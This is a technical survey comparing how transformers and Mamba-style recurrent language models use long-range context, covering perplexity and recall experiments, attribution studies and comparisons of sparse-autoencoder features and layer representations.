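Saying that a model uses long-range context may mean that it can retrieve a particular fact from far back, that distant text improves its predictions of ordinary writing, or that an attribution method gives distant tokens high scores. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose that text more than 2,000 tokens back helps with only 1% of the words in a novel, mostly names, but makes each of those words about seven times as likely. The average loss over the novel falls by only 0.02, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, falls by 2%. Researchers could easily miss this effect if they looked only at average predictions, but they would see it if they tested the model's recall of the names.

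### How much distant text improves predictions

The earliest detailed evidence comes from *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018), which trained LSTMs on news and Wikipedia articles, then altered the preceding text at test time and measured how much the loss rose. The models needed only the most recent 150 tokens for news and 250 for Wikipedia to come within about 1% of their best perplexity. Changing their size and training settings changed their perplexity but not how much context they needed. Rare words needed more than 200 tokens of context, while frequent words needed about 50 and determiners such as "the" about 10.

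The LSTMs also retained distant text only coarsely. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the loss, but replacing it with random text did, so the models kept some record of which words had occurred but not of their order. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested words whose only earlier mention was more than 50 tokens back. Replacing that mention with a different word made no difference, but removing all the distant text did. The LSTMs were apparently using the distant text to narrow down the topic, not to copy the word.

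Transformers built for long inputs also gained little from distant text on average. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that accepts 8,192 tokens, on books published before 1919. Most of its layers attend only to nearby text, but the top two can also attend to distant tokens with similar content. Perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens of distant text hardly changed it.

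A version of the Routing Transformer with only local attention had higher perplexity than the full model, but the gap was about the same at every context length. Most of the full model's advantage therefore seems to come from handling nearby text better, even though its extra attention was meant to reach further back. Lower perplexity alone isn't evidence that an architecture uses distant context.

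The model did use long-range context for particular tokens, though the average didn't show it. For tokens whose last mention was more than 2,000 tokens back, the Routing Transformer kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens, while the local version did not. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in the heading "Chapter V". The previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens earlier. When Sun and colleagues changed that earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, which makes the correct numeral at least 22,000 times less likely.

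Average perplexity can level off as the context grows, even for a perfect predictor. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a theoretical result by Sharan and colleagues (2018) showing that if the past and future of a text share only a limited amount of information, longer contexts can bring only marginal improvements on average.

All of these experiments altered text for models that had trained on normal text, so unfamiliar input could account for some of the damage. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this by training a new model for each alteration. They used the GPT-2 architecture and Wikipedia articles. One model received only nearby text, another also received 512 earlier tokens, and the rest received those 512 tokens in altered form. With $L$ for the loss, the share of usable information that an alteration removes is

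$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{nearby only}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

If the loss is 3.04 with nearby text only, 3.00 with the full text and 3.01 with the altered text, the alteration removes a quarter of the usable information. O'Connor and Andreas measured this share for predictions in the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for predictions in the next 256:

| Alteration of the 512 earlier tokens | Share removed, first 256 tokens | Share removed, next 256 tokens |
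|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Keep only nouns | 20% | none (predictions improved) |

These are shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Deleting words can't add information, but O'Connor and Andreas suspect that keeping only nouns helped because the shorter text gave the model less to overfit.

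Shuffling the distant text removed most of the transformer's gain from it but none of the LSTM's. Unfamiliar input can't explain this difference, because the transformer had trained on shuffled text and shuffling did not raise the LSTM's loss. The models therefore used distant word order differently. But the transformer had trained on about 50 times as much Wikipedia text as the LSTM, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as the architecture.

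O'Connor and Andreas also repeated some of their alterations only at test time. Deleting whole classes of words then raised the loss considerably, even where the retrained models had lost no usable information. A test-time comparison of Mamba and a transformer would therefore have the same bias as a perturbation test.

### Copying and lookup

Recall tests show a much clearer difference between architectures. The simplest is copying, where a model reads a string and then has to reproduce it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that any model with a fixed-size state must fail at this for long enough random strings. When the model begins to write, only its state distinguishes this string from any other. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can produce at most $|S|$ different answers. With an alphabet of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ strings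 of length $L$, so

$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

To be right half the time, the model needs a state of roughly $L \log_2 D$ bits, which grows in proportion to the string.

A two-layer transformer can copy a string by finding an earlier place where the last $n$ tokens occurred and outputting the token that followed them. This lookup fails only if some sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. Jelassi and colleagues show that for a random string of length $L$, with $D$ possible tokens, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters and $n = 5$, it is below 0.8%. The lookup needs memory that grows with the string, and the KV cache provides it.

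The proof has little bearing on strings of ordinary length, because real states are large. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. To test whether recurrent models learn to use their state this way, they trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models did. The largest LSTM they managed to train, with 40 million parameters, did not learn the task at that length.

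They then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Every model copied the short strings perfectly. Beyond 50 tokens, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and the LSTM, and much more gradually for the transformers. Transformers with rotary position encoding did far worse on long strings than those with no position encoding, while one with an encoding designed for this task stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Part of attention's apparent advantage therefore depends on how the model encodes position.

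Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences into the strings to find out how the best transformer copied. Repeats of up to four tokens had little effect on accuracy, but repeats of five or more lowered it, as would happen with a model that looks up the last five tokens.

Mamba's disadvantage on a lookup task disappeared when the order of the input changed. In one version, the model reads a string and then a short key from it, and must output the text that followed the key in the string. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. In the other version, the key comes first, and both models were perfect at every length tested, ahead of two of the transformers. With the key already in its state, a recurrent model can ignore everything that doesn't match. Recurrent models therefore struggle less with distance than with storing text before they can tell which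 part of it will matter, as they must whenever a question follows a long document.

Pretrained models show the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models, both trained on the Pile with the same tokeniser and ranging from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size, but the smallest Pythia was far better than the largest Mamba at copying passages of web text. It was also better at finding a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. Model size can't explain this, because the better model was about seven times smaller. The results also show that a model family can predict text slightly better on average and still be worse at recall.

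Shuffling the passages' words made copying harder for both families, but more so for Mamba, whose largest model's accuracy fell to zero at 300 tokens. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so this result fits the view that the fixed-size state limits recall. But Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models' states have enough bits, in principle, to hold such strings. The limit seems to be how much of its state the model learns to use for verbatim storage.

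The two 2.8-billion-parameter models answered questions about short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. In Waleffe and colleagues' more closely matched 8-billion-parameter pair, Mamba-2 was also still worse than the transformer at phone-book lookup after 3.5 trillion training tokens, so insufficient training probably does not fully explain the recall gap.

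### Long-context fine-tuning and newer designs

Pretrained models often do badly on long documents because they have had little practice with them. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMamba*, fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and a 3-billion-parameter transformer on the same data, which included about 200,000 examples with prompts of up to 6,000 tokens. The transformer was OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of the first Llama and unrelated to Llama-3. They tested both models on two collections of long-document tasks, with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens:

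| Model | LongBench-E before | LongBench-E after | L-Eval before | L-Eval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 13.57 | 28.99 | 17.54 | 22.69 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 8.39 | 24.63 | 15.29 | 22.19 |
| ReMamba, built on Mamba-2.8B | – | 27.86 | – | 23.83 |

Fine-tuning raised the LongBench-E scores of both the transformer and Mamba by 15 or 16 points, about three times the original gap between them. The gap shrank only from 5.2 to 4.4 points, but on L-Eval it shrank from 2.3 to 0.5. The remaining gap can't be attributed entirely to architecture, because the models still differ in pretraining data. It also varies by task, with the transformer leading by 16 points on code completion and Mamba leading by 6 on one set of questions that require combining several documents.

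ReMamba, the third model in the table, reads the prompt twice. After the first pass, it selects a few vectors from Mamba's last layer, and these replace part of the text on the second pass. At the settings Yuan and colleagues report, the first 1,080 tokens of a 6,000-token prompt become about ten vectors, yet the LongBench-E score rises by 3.2 points. With randomly selected vectors, ReMamba scored about the same as the ordinary fine-tuned Mamba. The ordinary model must have been getting very little from those tokens, or reading them made it worse at using what came later. Its average score peaked at 4,000-token inputs, although it had trained on longer ones.

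*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 pure Mamba, pure attention and hybrid models, mostly with about 430 million parameters. All were trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, in 4,000-token sequences. Across the models, perplexity on long texts correlated strongly with commonsense reasoning (0.81) but only moderately with recall (0.54), which is further evidence that average prediction and recall should be measured separately.

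In the larger versions (1.3 billion parameters), hybrids consistently did better than pure models. Hybrids that run Mamba and attention in sequence had better recall in short contexts, and those that run them in parallel did better in long ones. But the attention layers cover only the most recent 2,000 tokens, so the results for pure attention models do not show how full attention would perform. Lee and colleagues also improved recall without changing the architecture, by continuing training on text that included paraphrased sentences. This helped more than DeciMamba, which drops less important tokens in Mamba's deeper layers. Recall scores therefore depend on the training text as well as the kind of layer.

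### Which Mamba channels carry distant information

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of Mamba's trouble with long inputs by plotting implicit attention separately for individual channels of Mamba-130M. They counted a token as within a channel's reach if its weight exceeded 0.001. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the length used in training, most channels reached back only a short way, while some covered the whole text. Ye and colleagues call these local and global channels.

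On texts of 16,000 tokens, the global channels did not extend their reach to match. The reason lies in how the decay accumulates. The fraction of the state that survives from the start of a text to position $L$ is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L} A_k = \exp\left(A \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Delta_k\right)$$

where $A$ is negative and every step size $\Delta_k$ is positive, so each new token adds to the decay. Suppose a channel keeps 10% of its initial state over 2,000 tokens. If later tokens have similar step sizes, it keeps $0.1^8$, or one part in 100 million, over 16,000. An architecture that can in principle carry information any distance has learned decay rates suited to its training length.

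Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the decay. In the global channels, their method skips tokens with small step sizes, so those tokens neither write to the state nor shrink it. It skips enough of them to bring the total decay back to what the channel had at its training length, and requires no retraining. Average LongBench-E scores rose for two Mamba models and for Zamba2, a hybrid:

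| Model | Unmodified | With LongMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37 | 17.33 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21 | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 11.43 | 17.82 |

The hybrid's advantage shrank from about 3 points to 0.5, which suggests that much of the advantage came from Mamba's decay at unfamiliar lengths. The hybrid also decayed at such lengths, despite its attention layers. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks, the unmodified Zamba2 averaged only 7% at 16,000 tokens, four times its training length. LongMamba raised this average to 32%. On a RULER task that hides a passkey among essays, it raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 0 to 73%.

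These gains are good evidence that accumulated decay limits recall beyond the training length, but the evidence for two distinct kinds of channel is weaker. Ye and colleagues call a channel global if the fraction of its state that survives the training length exceeds a threshold, which they chose for each model by trying several values on LongBench-E. The threshold was 0.05 for Mamba2-1.3B but $10^{-30}$ for Mamba-1.4B. At a constant rate of decay, a channel at the lower threshold loses half its state about every 20 tokens, so many of the channels treated as global in Mamba-1.4B may carry almost nothing across 2,000 tokens. A more direct test of the division would be to switch off only the channels with the slowest decay and check whether recall fails while local prediction survives.

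Choosing the thresholds on LongBench-E also makes the scores in the table somewhat optimistic. But the choice mattered little for Mamba2-1.3B, which scored between 14.9 and 17.3 at every threshold tried in a separate check.

### Where relevant tokens lie in Mamba and Llama

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attributions for Mamba-130M, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to find which earlier tokens each model relied on when it wrote a given word, which recall scores don't show. They took all 127 inputs of up to 8,192 tokens from a long-document version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and prompted each model to summarise the text, generating ten tokens. For each generated token, they found the ten most relevant earlier tokens and recorded how far back these were. They used MambaLRP for Mamba and an LRP method designed for transformers for the two Llamas.

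| | Mamba-130M | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the most relevant tokens | mostly the last few, with some across the whole input | spread more evenly across the input | mostly recent, with more at middle distances than for Mamba |
| Kind of token | meaningful words | mostly line breaks and start-of-text markers | meaningful words |
| Continuation of one 8,000-token input | "The mall is located in the heart of the city" | one Cyrillic letter, repeated | "The mall is anchored by Hudson's Bay, Walmart" |

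In one example, Mamba had to complete a sentence with the year of an album's release and wrote 1972. The tokens relevant to this answer included earlier dates in the text and evidence for that year. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that Mamba uses long-range information and that transformers can too.

Judged only by the positions of the tokens the attribution method picked, Llama-2 appears to use the most long-range context of the three models, even though its output beyond its training length was nonsense. An attribution method that picked tokens at random would make any model look strongly long-range, because about 88% of the tokens in an 8,192-token input lie more than 1,000 tokens back. Evidence of long-range use also has to include which tokens the method picked and whether they are relevant to the output.

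The same caution applies to Mamba's distant tokens. The charts plot 12,700 positions per model (ten tokens for each of ten predictions on 127 inputs) on a logarithmic scale, which makes even a handful of distant tokens visible. The ten highest-ranked tokens are also always included, even if some have little relevance. The perturbation tests that support MambaLRP used short texts such as film reviews and biographies, so they don't establish how accurate its rankings are over thousands of tokens. The 1972 example is more persuasive than the charts because its distant tokens make sense as evidence for the answer.

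The longest inputs here were also about four times the length Mamba was trained on (2,000 tokens for Mamba-130M, according to Ye and colleagues), compared with twice for Llama-2. Mamba's text remained fluent, but a model may need only nearby words to write fluently. Its summary of a 4,000-token input began "The following is a summary of the history of the", which would fit almost any document, whereas Llama-3's opening, "The following is a summary of Finn's head coaching", depended on the particular text.

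The models wrote different words, so the attributions explain different predictions, and a better attribution method would not solve this problem. Writing "the heart of the city" requires less information from distant tokens than listing the shops in a particular mall. Llama-3's greater use of middle distances could therefore reflect its more specific summaries, which an 8-billion-parameter model would probably write whatever its architecture. Giving both models the same continuation and explaining the same word in each would remove the difference in wording.

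The attribution rules may add to Mamba's apparent preference for recent tokens. At each of Mamba's output gates, MambaLRP leaves half of the relevance at the current position, which could make the relevant tokens look more recent than they are. The transformer method has no matching step in attention. Efficient transformers built for long inputs also favor recent tokens, according to work by Qin and colleagues (2023) cited in *Lost in the Middle*, so the bias isn't unique to recurrence.

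No two models in the comparison differ only in architecture, so the role of size and training data remains open. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the mismatch in size to argue for Mamba. If a model as small as Mamba-130M can pick out relevant words from thousands of tokens back, they reason, long-range context use can't require a large model. This argument depends only on the attributions being correct, but showing that architecture explains Llama-3's greater use of middle distances would require a more closely matched pair, such as the Pythia and Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues tested.

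### A correct passkey from the wrong sentence

Attributions can also show when a model passes a recall test for the wrong reason. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter hides one fact in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated sentences about grass, sky and mountains, at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They tested a Mamba-2.8B model fine-tuned to follow instructions and kept the texts within its fine-tuning length of 2,048 tokens.

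The experimenters scored the explanation as well as the answer. Their measure, explanation-based retrieval accuracy, checks whether the two tokens that MambaLRP ranks highest match the needle's position. They used two because the top-ranked token was usually the one just before the answer, and the evidence usually ranked second. In the main test, the relevant tokens matched the needle's position well, so the model appeared to be finding the passkey where the experimenters had put it.

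In another example, the passkey was 6300 and the text also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the correct passkey, but MambaLRP attributed the last three digits to the room number and not to the sentence that stated the passkey. An ordinary recall test would count this as a success, but the same behaviour might have produced a wrong answer if the room number had been different.

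The model may have already written the 6 and needed only to find an earlier 6 and copy what followed it. Either sentence would work for this, so copying from the wrong one would not show that the model had misunderstood the question. The attribution could also be mistaken. Changing the room to 6400 while leaving the passkey at 6300 would help to test this. If the model then answered 6400, it had been copying from the wrong sentence.

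## Whether internal features and representations match across architectures

Attribution scores can show that two models relied on the same words, but not whether they represented those words in the same way. Researchers test this by comparing the models' activations, either one feature at a time or by their overall shape in each layer.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the features of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those of Mamba-130M. The two models share a training corpus (the Pile) and a tokeniser. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after every layer, which made 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each SAE takes a vector $x$ of 768 numbers and computes

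$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{24{,}576} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises the total activation, so only a few features are active on each token.

They then ran both models on one million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated with it best:

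$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \text{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

where $v$ lists a feature's activation on every token. This score depends on how strongly features fire as well as where. Suppose two features fire on the same 10 tokens out of 1,000. If their strengths agree, the correlation is 1. If one feature has strength 3 on five of those tokens and 1 on the other five, and the other feature has the reverse, the correlation is only about 0.60.

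The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two SAEs trained on the same activations also learn somewhat different features. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with fewer things changed:

| Pythia-160M's features matched with those of | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the same Pythia, with new SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
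| a Pythia trained from another seed | SAE training, initialisation and data order | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | all of these and the architecture | 0.74 |

Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, but two Pythia models also fall 0.24 short of matching each other. Changing the architecture accounts for the remaining 0.02.

Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the same two models when they compared individual neurons instead of SAE features. A neuron's position in a layer is arbitrary in a way that depends on the architecture, and a transformer's neurons have no clear counterpart in Mamba.

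An average can hide features that only one model has, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. The remaining 10% is about 29,000 features, some of which may depend on attention. Matching the original Pythia with a third one would show how much the differences vary when the architecture stays the same.

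The gap of 0.02 may also be slightly too small, because Mamba has 24 dictionaries and the second Pythia has 12, and searching twice as many candidates tends to find a higher maximum. Still, this is the best-controlled comparison of features between the two architectures, and it shows little sign that they represent ordinary text differently.

### Why simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity based on the text examples that activated it most. The simplest features, such as one that fires only on an opening bracket, often had correlations near 1. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features for the same broad theme can activate in the same places but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation, as in the 10-token case above. Features with correlations below 0.2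 mostly had no discernible meaning.

Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so their lower scores against Mamba are not by themselves evidence of an architectural difference. Subtracting the score between seeds removes much of the effect of complexity.

Matches between one-token features are weak evidence that two models work alike. Both models receive the identity of the current token as input, and the residual stream carries it forward. A feature for the opening bracket could match before either model had computed anything. Repeating the search on untrained versions of both models would show how much of the 0.74 comes from the input alone.

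The average is also a poor measure of how well Mamba matches features that depend on words hundreds of tokens back. Such features are probably a small share of the total, and Wang and colleagues cut the SAE training documents to 1,024 tokens. Mamba could lack many of these features without changing the average much.

Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Scores were somewhat higher when Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia instead, mainly because more of Mamba's features are simple ones from early layers. Mamba's first seven layers matched mostly with Pythia's first three, although proportional scaling would predict only the first six.

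Wang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced Mamba with RWKV-169M, though the correlations were slightly lower. They suggest that SAE training or some unknown factor could be responsible, and they do not conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is.

All these scores measure whether features activate together. They don't show how a model computes a feature or what later layers do with it, so Wang and colleagues used interventions to trace Mamba's induction circuit.

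### The claim that 99.98% of features align

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compare one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one middle layer of Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They conclude that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature.

Their measure is Jaccard similarity, which ignores the strength of activations. It divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does:

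$$J(m,p) = \frac{|a_m \cap a_p|}{|a_m \cup a_p|}$$

where $a_m$ and $a_p$ are the sets of tokens that activate a Mamba feature and a Pythia feature. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, Nagaraj and colleagues took the highest score with any Pythia feature. All of these best scores lay between 0.234 and 0.411. They then defined "aligned" as a score above 0.35, which 12,285 features reached.

The 99.98% depends on the threshold of 0.35, which they acknowledge choosing after looking at the range of scores. At 0.42 no feature would count as aligned, and at 0.23 every feature would. A score of 0.35 is also not high in absolute terms. For two features that fire equally often, a score of 0.35 means that only about half of the tokens that activate one also activate the other, and even for the best pair the share is only about 58%.

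Whether 0.35 is better than chance depends on how often the features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens have an expected score of about 0.005, so 0.35 would be well above chance. If each fires on half of all tokens, the expected score is 0.33. Taking the best of 32,768 candidates raises the chance level further. Nagaraj and colleagues recommend that future work measure this baseline with random pairs of features.

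The absence of high scores is puzzling. Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for more than 30% of Pythia's features, and two features that both detect an opening bracket should have a Jaccard score near 1. One possible reason is that Nagaraj and colleagues count any activation above zero, so faint activations count as much as strong ones. Another is that a few Pythia features fire on nearly every token. The Jaccard score between a feature that always fires and any Mamba feature is simply the Mamba feature's firing rate. Mamba features that each fire on 35% to 41% of tokens would then all pass the threshold, whatever they represent. Counting how many different Pythia features appear among the best matches would test this explanation.

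The models and their SAEs also differ in size. Mamba-130M has nearly twice as many parameters as Pythia-70M, but its SAE has only 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768. Each Mamba feature therefore has more chances of a match, and the smaller Mamba dictionary may force unrelated patterns into one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that fires on timestamps, slashes in web addresses and hyphens, while its Pythia match fires only on line breaks after timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's limited state causes this mixing, but accept that the smaller dictionary might too. Roy and colleagues withdrew their earlier feature counts because their SAEs were also mismatched.

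The result therefore adds little to the evidence that Mamba and transformers share features. Wang and colleagues' numbers are smaller but more informative because they come with seed baselines.

### Where representations diverge: the last layers

Comparisons of whole layers find clearer differences, especially near the output. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares a Mamba model with four transformers (Pythia, SmolLM2, OLMo and Qwen). It uses a nearest-neighbour match rate, which measures how much two models' activations agree on which items are closest together. At the final layer, pairs of transformers averaged 0.388 on one set of test items and 0.474 on another, while pairs that included Mamba averaged 0.230 and 0.306. All four Mamba pairs scored below all six transformer pairs on both sets.

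The transformers come from different developers and have different training data, so their scores roughly show how much models differ even when they all use attention. Mamba's scores fall outside that range, but even its weakest pairing scored at least 35 times the chance level. Three-quarters of the way through the models, the gap between the two groups was almost zero (0.014 and 0.004).

The final-layer gap seems to come partly from the transformers. Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo rearrange their representations sharply on entering the last layer, and tend to do so in a shared direction, whereas Mamba changes only mildly. Qwen, also a transformer, changes even less than Mamba, so this late rearrangement is not a general property of transformers. The comparison also includes only one Mamba model, so it can't separate the effect of recurrence from how that model prepares its output.

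Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, studied more models: six transformers, nine recurrent models (which they group together as state-space models) and six hybrids. They measured how varied the token vectors are at each layer with effective rank. Stack the vectors for a text into a matrix, and let $\sigma_k$ be its singular values, which measure the spread of the vectors along independent directions. Then

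$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Hoang and colleagues divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

On average, the transformers had 87.3% of their peak effective rank at the final layer, compared with 55.2% for the recurrent models. The peaks were similar (0.476 and 0.493). The table shows some of the individual models. The five Pythia and Mamba models share a training corpus and tokeniser, so they are the closest comparison.

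| Model | Peak rank | Share left at the final layer | Final rank, trained | Final rank, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.470 | 93.3% | 0.444 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.525 | 91.4% | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.558 | 35.4% | 0.201 | 0.625 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.606 | 30.1% | 0.186 | 0.679 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.488 | 36.0% | 0.180 | 0.732 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3B (recurrent) | 0.431 | 92.2% | 0.407 | 0.774 |
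| Qwen2.5-32B (transformer) | 0.571 | 63.2% | 0.372 | 0.554 |

Mamba loses much more of its rank than Pythia does, and the difference barely changes with model size. But Gated DeltaNet is also recurrent and keeps as much of its rank as Pythia does, so recurrence alone can't explain Mamba's loss of rank. Mamba's tied embeddings may also contribute, because they require its final vectors to work with the same table that encodes the input.

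The last column shows the effect of training. When Hoang and colleagues replaced most of each model's weights with random numbers, the order reversed, and the recurrent models had much higher final ranks than the transformers. This test might have favoured the recurrent models, because their token embeddings were randomised while the transformers kept theirs. A second control, using completely untrained 24-layer models, avoids this problem. The final rank was 0.91 for Mamba and between 0.16 and 0.27 for a transformer. Mamba therefore loses variety because of what it learns, not because its layers can't preserve it.

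*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) gives a theoretical account of over-smoothing in state-space models, where the representations of different tokens become more alike with depth, as researchers had already found in transformers. Hoang and colleagues' results for an untrained Mamba complicate this account, because they suggest that stacking recurrent layers doesn't by itself make representations much more alike, at least as measured by effective rank.

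Other measures of variety can disagree with effective rank. On news articles, the effective rank of a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 dropped from 0.423 to 0.170 in its later layers, but the average cosine similarity between its token vectors hardly changed (0.947 to 0.911). Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few directions with the largest values, while effective rank also reflects the many directions with small values.

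Hoang and colleagues also measured how steadily activations change from layer to layer. They averaged each activation's distance from the midpoint of its values in the layers before and after, then divided by its spread across all layers. Lower scores mean steadier change. Deeper models tend to score lower, so only models of equal depth are comparable. At 24 layers, five recurrent models scored between 0.244 and 0.263, and two transformers scored 0.289 and 0.324. The recurrent models all scored lower, but two transformers are too few to establish a general difference.

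### Whether the lost variety matters

A low effective rank would matter for distant context if it meant the model had lost the information it needed. Hoang and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether it had. They gave each model a list of 35 random key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, then trained the probe to predict the position of the requested pair from the last token's activations. There were 11 possible positions, so guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

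The probe found the position 99.8% of the time at Pythia-2.8B's best layer, compared with 70.7% for Mamba-2.8B. The recurrent models did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, averaging 40.7% there while the transformers averaged 88.2%. This agrees with the recall tests, in which Mamba had trouble storing text when nothing yet indicated which part would matter.

But effective rank does not explain the result. Hoang and colleagues also tested a hybrid version of Mamba-2 in which six of the 64 layers use attention. On this task, effective rank in the final layer was 11.7% of its peak in the hybrid and 10.0% in the pure Mamba-2. But the probe found the position 90.8% of the time in the hybrid's final layer and only 55.1% of the time in Mamba-2's. A few directions can carry the position even after effective rank has fallen sharply.

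Effective rank therefore reliably describes how spread out the vectors are, but it is a poor guide to what a model can still use. The probe is more relevant to the question of distant context, but it also has limits. A model could retrieve the right value without keeping a readable record of where it found it, and even if such a record exists, it might not affect the answer.

### Comparing function by removing activations

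Two models with similar activations could still use them for different purposes. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the use of activations more directly in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They ablated groups of activations in Mamba-130M and in GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, and measured the effect on prompts that ask for a fact, such as a country's capital. Perplexity rose for all nine types of fact in Mamba but fell for seven of the nine in GPT-2, so the ablation mostly improved the transformer's predictions. Mohan and colleagues report a 394% increase for Mamba, but that figure is for one type of fact, the original network of a television programme. The average over all nine is about 198%.

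This looks like a large functional difference, but the interventions may not be equivalent. Mohan and colleagues selected activations in Mamba by how much they vary with its step size, and 668 of 768 qualified. GPT-2 has no step size, so no set of its activations is an exact counterpart. The result could mean that Mamba stores facts in fewer places, or that the intervention damaged more of Mamba. Mamba's outputs were also generally more sensitive to small changes in its activations, with an average gradient sensitivity of 75.7 compared with 17.6 for GPT-2. Training data is another confound, because the GPT-2 model was trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba-130M was trained on the far larger Pile.

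### Which tools carried over

Barez and colleagues caution that many interpretability techniques don't apply directly to Mamba and RWKV, but Paulo and colleagues found that most of the tools they tried worked on both architectures with little or no change. These claims are compatible because Paulo and colleagues chose tools that read or alter the residual stream and don't require attention heads.

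The *tuned lens* worked on both recurrent models. It applies its trained transformation to the activations at layer $\ell$ and then uses the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

As in transformers, the tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer. Mamba's tied embeddings distorted its logit lens predictions in early layers. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the tied embeddings also explain why the tuned lens had higher perplexity in Mamba than in Pythia or RWKV-v4 at the same relative depth.

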